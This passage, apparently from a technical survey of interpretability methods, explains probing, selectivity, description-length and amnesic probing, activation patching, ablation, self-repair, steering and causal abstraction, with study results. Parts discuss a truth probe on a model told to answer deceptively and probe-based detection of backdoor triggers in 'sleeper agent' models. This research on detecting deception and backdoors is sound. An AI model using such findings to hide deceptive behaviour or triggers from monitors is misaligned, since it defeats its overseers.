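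selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model built from BiLSTMs. The table gives percentages for its first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but it was far better at learning the random ones. Its high accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, randomly switches off some of a probe's units during training. It did not reliably help.

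Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to matter. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but their selectivity was higher (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read a word's identity more easily from the first layer, which helps them predict both real and random tags.

A control task measures memorisation, but a probe can also succeed by reading a different property that is correlated with the one being tested. Shen and colleagues try to separate correlated properties by reversing the probe. Their "encoding probe" predicts the hidden state from known features, such as a word's identity and grammatical category. They remove one group of features, refit the probe, and measure how much less of the variance in the hidden states it explains. In models of text and speech, syntactic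 features and word-level features each explained variance that the other did not.

The reversed probe also measures different features on a common scale, which ordinary probes lack. In a speech model, Shen and colleagues could identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures do not show which influences the hidden state more. But the common scale is a share of variance, so the reversed probe, like PCA, would make grammatical number look like a minor feature of the invented model.

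### Counting bits instead of errors

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data or adjustable weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for this difference. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to send that label. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 bits when p is 0.99.

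Bob cannot decode the message without the same probe, so the total must also include the cost of the probe. The "online" code accounts for this indirectly. Alice sends a first small block of t₁ labels without a probe, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue in this way until Bob has everything:

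L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_s Σ_i log₂ p_s(y_i | h_i)

Here p_s is the probe after training on s blocks, and i runs over the labels in the next block. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the hidden states, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits to encode. Random tags take many bits for longer because the probe has to learn them word by word.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment on ELMo with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones, a difference of 5.6 points. The online code needed 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. A second method, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the code length, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. Changing the probe's size affected the code lengths less than it affected accuracy.

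Selectivity is misleading for ELMo's initial word vectors, which do not depend on context. The probe was less accurate on the real tags (93.7%) than on the random ones (96.3%), so its selectivity was negative. This makes sense because "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while its random tag never changes. The real tags were still much easier to learn, with an online code of 173 kilobits against 302 for the random tags.

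### What a perfect probe would find

These methods treat a powerful probe as a hazard. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always choose the most accurate probe they can get, however complex it is. If the aim is to measure how much information a hidden state R contains about a property T, the natural quantity is the mutual information

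I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Researchers can't compute H(T | R) directly, but the average number of bits a probe needs per label can never be lower than it. Subtracting that average from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit on the information, and a better probe brings the limit closer to the true value. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the information.

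The same reasoning implies that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself. The model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they cannot contain information about its syntax that the sentence lacks. No information is lost either if different sentences always produce different hidden states, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from them. This condition almost certainly holds for vectors of real numbers. The argument does not depend on training, so it should apply equally to most networks with random weights. However, it ignores the limited precision of numbers in a computer, and Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the function that recovers the words may be extremely hard to learn.

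Another experiment compared BERT with a control that uses only the identity of each word. BERT had more estimated information about parts of speech than the control in only five of eleven languages. It had more about the grammatical relation between two words in all eleven, but at most 12% more.

The argument is convincing about the quantity of information, but that quantity is uninteresting because it depends only on the input. Researchers who train probes usually want to know whether the model has put the information into a convenient form. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a more formal definition of "ease of extraction", and selectivity and code length can both be seen as attempts to measure it. Linear probes are a good place to start because attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying hidden states by matrices, so the model's next step can easily extract a property that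 a linear probe can read.

How easily a probe can extract information depends heavily on the choice of labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) gives an example from a model trained on records of Othello games. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a square held a black or a white stone, and the probes were right only 62% to 75% of the time. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe would have to reverse its output on every other move, which a weighted sum can't do. A low score may therefore mean that the information is present but the researchers chose the wrong labels for it.

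### Information the model does not use

A model may not need information that is easy to extract from its hidden states. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense was the same in every example. Tense could not help with this task, but probes could still recover it from the trained networks' hidden states with accuracy well above chance. The networks' initial word vectors were an important source of such information.

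In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested use by removing what a probe had found and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. If w is the list of weights in a two-label linear probe, the altered hidden state is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

This sets the hidden state's component along w to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

Removing one direction is often not enough. Suppose the invented model's hidden state has a third number that always equals the second but that no later step uses. The hidden state for "The dogs near the gate" is now (4, 1, 1). A probe with w = (0, 0, 1) predicts grammatical number perfectly. Removing this direction gives (4, 1, 0), and the model still writes "are" because it chooses the verb from the second number. Researchers who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model does not use grammatical number.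 If they train a new probe on the altered hidden states, the new probe has w = (0, 1, 0). Removing that direction too gives (4, 0, 0), and the model can no longer choose the verb.

Elazar and colleagues repeated these two steps, training a new probe each time. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not correspond to the property's importance for the model's task, so probe scores can't be used to rank properties by importance.

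Barez and colleagues describe problems with amnesic probing. If behaviour doesn't change after the information is removed, the model may have another copy of it or another way to reach the same answer. If behaviour does change, the removal may have damaged something else. Each direction that researchers remove can carry several properties, so repeating the procedure removes more of the target information but also more of everything else. Removing the same number of random directions gives a useful comparison, similar to the one Hao and Linzen made with BERT.

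### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They gave the model simple factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded its hidden state in layer 20 just before it wrote "True" or "False". The probe's AUROC was 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

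They then used a sparse autoencoder to split each hidden state into features, so that h ≈ Σ f_i d_i, where f_i is the strength of feature i and d_i is its direction. They ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used |w·d_i|, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The other used the average size of the gradient of

M = score for "True" − score for "False"

with respect to f_i, which estimates how sensitive the model's answer is to the feature. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common. That is a small overlap, although chance would produce only about 2.

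Tiwari and colleagues subtracted selected features from the hidden state. The table shows the percentage of answers that then switched between "True" and "False". "Shared" features were near the top of both the probe's and the model's rankings, and "probe-only" features were near the top of only the probe's.

| Features removed | Main experiment | Average of five repeats | Rankings tested on new statements |
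|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 13 to 27 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Probe-only | 6 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Random | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The largest gap, 27% against 6%, is in the first column and comes from removing 54 shared features. With 16 features, the 27% dropped to 13%. On new statements, the shared features changed less than one and a half times as many answers as the probe-only ones. The shared features changed more answers in every comparison, so the effect appears to be real but smaller than the largest figure suggests.

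The direction the probe found does affect the model's behaviour, though the paper's title could suggest otherwise. Removing the whole direction switched 18.1% of the answers. But the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features were responsible, because a feature can line up closely with the probe and yet be nearly inactive on the statements in question. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both alignment and activity, removing them switched 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that lined up most closely.

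They had another reason to distrust lists of features taken from a probe's weights. An ordinary linear probe, fitted by logistic regression, correctly classified at least 98% of its training examples however strongly they penalised large weights. But the probe's 30 most influential features varied greatly with the penalty. When they compared the list for the strongest penalty with the list for no penalty, only 7% of the features on either list were on both. As in the invented model with two copies of grammatical number, many sets of weights can produce equally good predictions.

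These results are evidence that the model uses the features, but they don't establish what role the features play. In one test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so it did not become more honest. The features might represent whether the statement is true, or just a tendency to write "True". Tiwari and colleagues don't claim that the features are a general mechanism for deception, and they studied only one layer of one model in depth.

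### Do hidden states reveal more than the output?

Probes can often predict whether a model's answer is wrong. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on hidden states at the tokens that contain the exact answer, and it detected errors better than existing methods. They concluded that models encode information about the truthfulness of their own outputs. However, the classifiers generalised only between tasks that require similar skills, which is evidence against a single, universal signal of truth.

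Such a probe can score highly even if the model doesn't represent its own error. The probe learns from answers that people have marked right or wrong, so it can learn that questions about certain topics tend to go badly. A classifier given only the question could learn this too. To show that hidden states contain more information than this, researchers have to compare the probe with the best predictor they can build from everything visible outside the model.

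*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) made this comparison with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one task, the model read a description of a hacking technique or software weakness and had to recall its official identifier. An answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that does not exist. In the other task, the model answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Li and colleagues combined five kinds of outside information: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation, such as token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added the prediction of a hidden-state probe and measured the change in AUROC.

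| Task and model | Outside information | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The hidden states predicted errors best on the identifier task, but they also added the least there. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the identifier reached an AUROC of 0.98, because it could learn which identifiers were likely to be invented. This shows that a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 may add almost nothing to what is already visible. The tiny gain does not prove that the hidden states contain little extra information, since there was almost no room for improvement.

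The multiple-choice gains are larger, but they depend on the type of probe and on how much of the output the comparison includes. Llama's output often included an explanation as well as the selected option, but the original comparison used only the option's text. When Li and colleagues included the full response, Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. With an MLP instead of a linear probe, Qwen's gain fell to 0.0045, which was not clearly different from zero.

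Other work suggests that the advantage varies a great deal between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes of the hidden state just before the model started to answer with classifiers that saw only features of the question. On a set of 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by about 2 percentage points, which was within the normal variation between tests. On two other sets of trivia questions, Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states improved it by 21 to 25 points, which was several times Qwen's improvement on one set and about twice on the other. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on another.

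Kazei notes that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. That training may therefore have produced part of the signal, though Kazei did not test this directly. Kazei also left the model's output probabilities out of the comparison, so some of Llama's large advantage might be achievable without reading its hidden states.

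*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether errors could be predicted before they appeared in the text. It used a "looped" model, which runs its hidden states through the same layers several times. A probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a simple classifier that counted words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens. But a fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than the word-count classifier did, and across questions the probe did not beat the fine-tuned model.

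If a model's hidden states contain private knowledge about its own mistakes, a probe trained on them should predict those mistakes better than a probe trained on another model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found no such advantage in a standard evaluation. They suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right, so any model's hidden states can indicate which questions are hard. Private knowledge might then show up only on questions where the models disagree.

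Hidden states may also fail to distinguish some errors from correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, found that when a model recalls something false, its hidden states largely overlap with those for true answers, and standard detectors miss the error. The hidden states for another type of false answer form separate clusters, which makes those errors easy to detect. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true. A probe trained mostly on the second type of error could get an excellent score and still miss the first.

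For some purposes, a probe only needs to detect a difference reliably. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the average hidden states for the two answers. Using this difference as a direction, they could recognise prompts that set off the hidden behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, without having used any examples of that behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this result to the trigger moving the hidden states so far that many other directions would have separated them too, so the probe's accuracy is not strong evidence that the direction is the model's representation of danger.

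## Changing a hidden state to see what the model does

Interventions change a model's internal state during a run. They can provide evidence that probes do not, namely that the model uses the information in that state. They are weaker evidence of what role the information plays, because the model may respond to an altered state in ways it normally would not.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes one component's contribution. To ablate an attention head, for example, researchers can replace its output with zeros, its average output over many texts, or its output on an unrelated text. Suppose a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and continues with "Paris". If ablating a head makes "Paris" much less likely, the head was probably helping to produce it.

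Activation patching compares two chosen prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which should produce "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one hidden state, or one component's output, with the saved version from the first run.

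If the third run produces "Paris", the replaced part carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The two names should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.

Steering adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state, whatever the prompt:

h′ = h + αv

A common choice for v is the difference between two averages, such as the average hidden state for landmarks in Paris minus the average for landmarks in Rome. The number α sets the strength of the change.

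To measure the effect of a patch, researchers often take the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other, before the final softmax. This difference equals

D = ln(P(Paris) / P(Rome))

and the effect of the patch is

effect = (D_patched − D_Colosseum) / (D_Eiffel − D_Colosseum)

The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the Eiffel Tower result. The table gives invented probabilities for patches of two attention heads, A and B.

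| Run | P(Paris) | P(Rome) | D | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower prompt | 0.80 | 0.01 | 4.38 | |
| Colosseum prompt | 0.01 | 0.80 | −4.38 | |
| Colosseum prompt, head A patched | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Colosseum prompt, head B patched | 0.001 | 0.88 | −6.78 | −0.27 |

Head A takes the model 58% of the way from one result to the other. Head B pushes against "Paris". A researcher who looked only at the probability of "Paris" could easily miss B, because that probability is already so low that it falls by just 0.009. Zhang and Nanda found a real case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, where measuring probability alone hid a head that works against the correct answer. They recommend measuring the difference in scores instead.

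Some patches succeed trivially. Replacing the last token's hidden state after the final layer always produces "Paris", because the prediction depends only on that state. Patches are more informative at intermediate layers, where only some hidden states carry the relevant information.

### Evidence that the model uses something

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains the limits of probes with an analogy. If block letters spelling a word are thrown into a pond, someone with a sensitive enough instrument might be able to identify the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. Similarly, a probe could detect "Paris" in a hidden state that no later layer uses.

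Patching tests whether later layers use the information in a hidden state. The patched run has the same prompt and weights as the ordinary Colosseum run, so any difference in the output must come from the replaced part. If patching changes the answer to the other landmark's city for many pairs of landmarks, as when "Rome" becomes "Paris", the model's later computation depends on something in that part.

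The patch does not show what that something is. It might be the city or the landmark's identity, which later layers use to look up the city.

### When later layers make up for the loss

Ablation can also make an important component look dispensable. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to a word's final score through the residual stream, with all other layers' outputs held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. One might expect the total effect to be larger, since ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output.

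"The Hydra Effect" reports ablations of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. Ablating a layer usually lowered the score of the model's favoured word by less than the layer had directly contributed to it, because later layers compensated. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the favoured word's score, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. An earlier study had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

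Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct word scored higher without the head.

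Part of this effect does not require any later component to take over the head's job. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the hidden state by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head often makes the hidden state shorter, and the division then amplifies everything that remains. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

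Suppose the correct word's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Layers also partly cancel one another when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, so each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. Random vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B would typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened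 later. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. They suggest that this is why steering often needs very large values of α.

A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. The direct effect is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out everything a component does through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them had large total effects.

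### Noise or another landmark

The result of a patch also depends on the second prompt. Researchers can replace "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", or keep it and add random noise to its token embeddings. Meng and colleagues (2022) used noise in a method called causal tracing, and concluded that models retrieve facts mainly in middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of patching the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, but with replacement the peak was hardly noticeable. Across versions of the experiment, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

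The two methods measure partly different things. The Colosseum prompt is still about a famous landmark in a European capital, so replacement cannot reveal components that handle only this shared information. Noise may destroy that information too. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss the noise results as an illusion. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

They were more concerned that noise disrupts the model's normal operation. They studied this in GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads find the correct name and copy it. In ordinary runs, these heads gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.58. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer, the heads favored "John" in the same way. When the researchers instead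 added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention, with average weights of 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

The researchers then restored the outputs of an earlier group of heads that determine where the copying heads attend. This fully recovered the original answer after replacement, but only about half of the difference in scores after noise. The noise had evidently disturbed more than the information they meant to remove. They recommend replacement wherever a suitable second prompt exists.

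Even researchers who follow that recommendation must choose how many layers to patch at once, and this choice affects the result. Meng and colleagues had patched several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda repeated this with groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, and the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. A sharp peak may therefore reflect several layers acting together, so researchers should not credit it to the middle layer.

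Replacement produces a realistic second prompt, but the patched run can still contain an unrealistic combination of hidden states, because one comes from the Eiffel Tower prompt and the others come from the Colosseum prompt. Steering can push hidden states further from normal. Liu (2026) reports in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* that Mishra and colleagues proved in 2026 that steering moves hidden states outside the set that prompts can produce. Whether this matters depends on how the network responds to the unfamiliar state.

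### A patch that creates its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can produce exactly the expected answer through a route the network never normally uses. Their simplest example takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first hidden number varies with the input x but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

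Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. To patch along a direction v of length 1, we change the hidden state h to h + (v·h′ − v·h)v, where h′ is the hidden state from the run with x = 5.

| Part patched | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂, both replaced completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

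The last patch works as well as patching h₃. Moving along the diagonal carries part of the variation in h₁ into h₂, which does affect the output. But h₂ is never 2 in an ordinary run. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the diagonal direction carries x through the network.

This can happen in many ways in an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP's second matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions don't affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues studied the sentences about Mary and John, where the model uses the order of the first two names to find the answer. They trained a search method to find a direction that, when patched, would make the model behave as if that order had changed. They ran the search on the neurons of one MLP and on the residual stream just after it.

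The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The middle column leaves out the part of the direction that the next relevant matrices ignore.

| Location | Direction found | Ignored part removed | Entire location patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

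The residual-stream direction passes these checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, where a patch along one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris.

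In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling these results illusions. They pointed out that inputs naturally cause variation along directions that the next step ignores, so even a faithful direction may contain an ignored part. In the small network, removing that part from h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A patch along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the only number that transmits x.

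This calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 again, but the same happens with the diagonal direction, so the test still doesn't distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden state in this network would swap their roles. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which makes the distinction less arbitrary.

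Wu and colleagues also questioned the experiments on real models. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues still consider the direction important, because a circuit can combine several components that each shift the scores. GPT-2 Small favours the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% reduction in the score difference would lower this to about 6 to 1, a substantial change even if the answer usually stays the same.

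The criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Such a direction might simply make the model output "Rome". Wu and colleagues recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on different ones.

The test for ignored parts cannot settle the dispute by itself. Patching the entire MLP does not have the same effect as patching the MLP direction, which is stronger evidence against that direction. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues also found the information about name order in the residual stream, where a patch changed about 70% of answers, and almost none in the MLP.

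### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing the model there should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues based an editing method, ROME, on this idea. ROME changes an MLP's second matrix from W₂ to W₂ + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For neuron values x, the edited MLP adds (b·x)a to its usual output. ROME sets b so that b·x is large when the model is processing "The Eiffel Tower", and a so that the addition makes the model more likely to output "Rome".

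Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact hardly predicts which layer is best for editing that fact. Makelov and colleagues report that editing can succeed even in layers that supposedly do not store the fact.

The formula suggests that this happens because the edit adds a new response to the Eiffel Tower on top of whatever the model already computes, without requiring the old fact to be in that layer. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention along a single direction can often closely approximate a ROME edit. When they removed the part of that direction that W₂ ignores, the intervention almost completely stopped working. The edit can therefore create a pathway in the same way as a patch. A successful edit shows that a layer can influence the answer, but not that the model normally retrieves the answer there.

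### Errors that a probe detects but steering does not correct

In the medical study mentioned above, Liu tested whether a direction that identifies a type of error could also be used to correct it. Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice medical questions ten times each. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least 60% of its attempts. The label describes only this pattern in the answers, not the process that produced them.

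A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%, so the distinction was decodable, but only weakly. Liu then tried 29 fixed steering set-ups on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, layer and strength. None reliably improved the model's accuracy.

In three set-ups that Liu examined in detail, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the model's answers but produced no net improvement. Steering along a direction shared by all the error types lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made little difference on average. The same software could steer the model's tendency to refuse requests, so a programming mistake is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

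Liu suggests that the overthinking direction overlaps with computation the model needs to answer correctly. Much of the overthinking signal may also be a consequence of the error instead of its cause, because it appears while the model is writing. Just before the model began its answer, a probe identified overthinking with only 54.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

These results do not rule out correcting the errors in other ways. Liu also trained a small network to make a different, non-linear change to each hidden state. This corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 right answers wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points.

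The probes were also useful without steering. When the model answered only the 60% of questions on which a separate correctness probe was most confident, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points.

### Designing a test of role

Researchers could apply the kind of test that Hu and colleagues ask for to the Eiffel Tower. Suppose they find a small set of directions at the end of the landmark's name, and patching along them changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". To find out what the directions encode, they could make the same patch in the prompt "The Colosseum was completed in the year". The model's answer should change to 1889 if the directions encode the landmark's identity, and stay the same if they encode only the city.

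The researchers should find the directions using one set of landmarks and test them on another, so that they do not mistake a direction that merely produces "Paris" for a general mechanism. They should also compare the result with that of patching the entire hidden state, and check that the patched values along these directions fall within the range that ordinary prompts produce.

Researchers can also test the directions on the model's own mistakes, without editing a hidden state. Millière and Buckner note that, on mainstream philosophical accounts, a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. If the directions encode the city the model is about to name, the hidden state's values along them should be typical of Rome whenever the model wrongly places a Paris landmark in Rome.

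If all these predictions hold, the experiment supports the claim that, for prompts of this kind, these directions carry information about the city and later layers use it to choose the answer. The experiment does not show how earlier layers work out the city, or whether the model uses the same directions when someone phrases the question differently. To test a complete account, researchers have to specify every step as an algorithm and predict the result of each patch. Wu and colleagues score such an account by how often the patched network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Even a perfect score supports the algorithm only for the interventions the researchers tried.

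## Matching a network to an algorithm

The strongest claim researchers make about a model's internal structure is that it implements a particular algorithm. This means that the model computes the algorithm's intermediate variables, and that these depend on one another as the algorithm specifies. Correct answers can't establish this, as the example of sorting algorithms showed, so researchers intervene on corresponding steps of the network and the algorithm and compare the results. Causal abstraction, the theory behind this comparison, makes the claim precise. But if researchers may translate hidden states into the algorithm's variables in any way they like, they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for its task.

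### A circuit that compares two pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because the objects match in both pairs. It is also yes for a diamond and a square next to a smiling face and a frowning face, because the objects differ in both pairs. The answer is no for a diamond and a square next to two smiling faces, because the objects match in only one pair.

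An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. As a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1, it has three rules:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

This circuit is a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and a function that computes each variable from others. An intervention replaces one of these functions, in the simplest case with a constant. For example, setting B₂ to 1 disconnects it from A₃ and A₄ but leaves the rule for C unchanged. A neural network is also a causal model, with its units as the variables.

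An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it had in a run on another input. On a network, this is activation patching. Researchers also make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree. They call the input that supplies the value the "source" and the input of the altered run the "base".

An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if there is a function τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω that pairs up their interventions, such that

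τ(result of running L with intervention i) = result of running H with intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation does not say where in the network each variable is. Researchers therefore usually ask for a *constructive* abstraction, in which every variable of the algorithm has its own group of units. The groups don't overlap, a separate function translates each one, and some units may belong to no group.

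### The same circuit in a small network

Geiger and colleagues give a network that implements the circuit. It has four inputs x, two hidden layers h and k with four units each, and one output y:

h = ReLU(xW₁), k = ReLU(hW₂), y = ReLU(kW₃)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and the Ws contain the weights. Unit by unit, these weights give:

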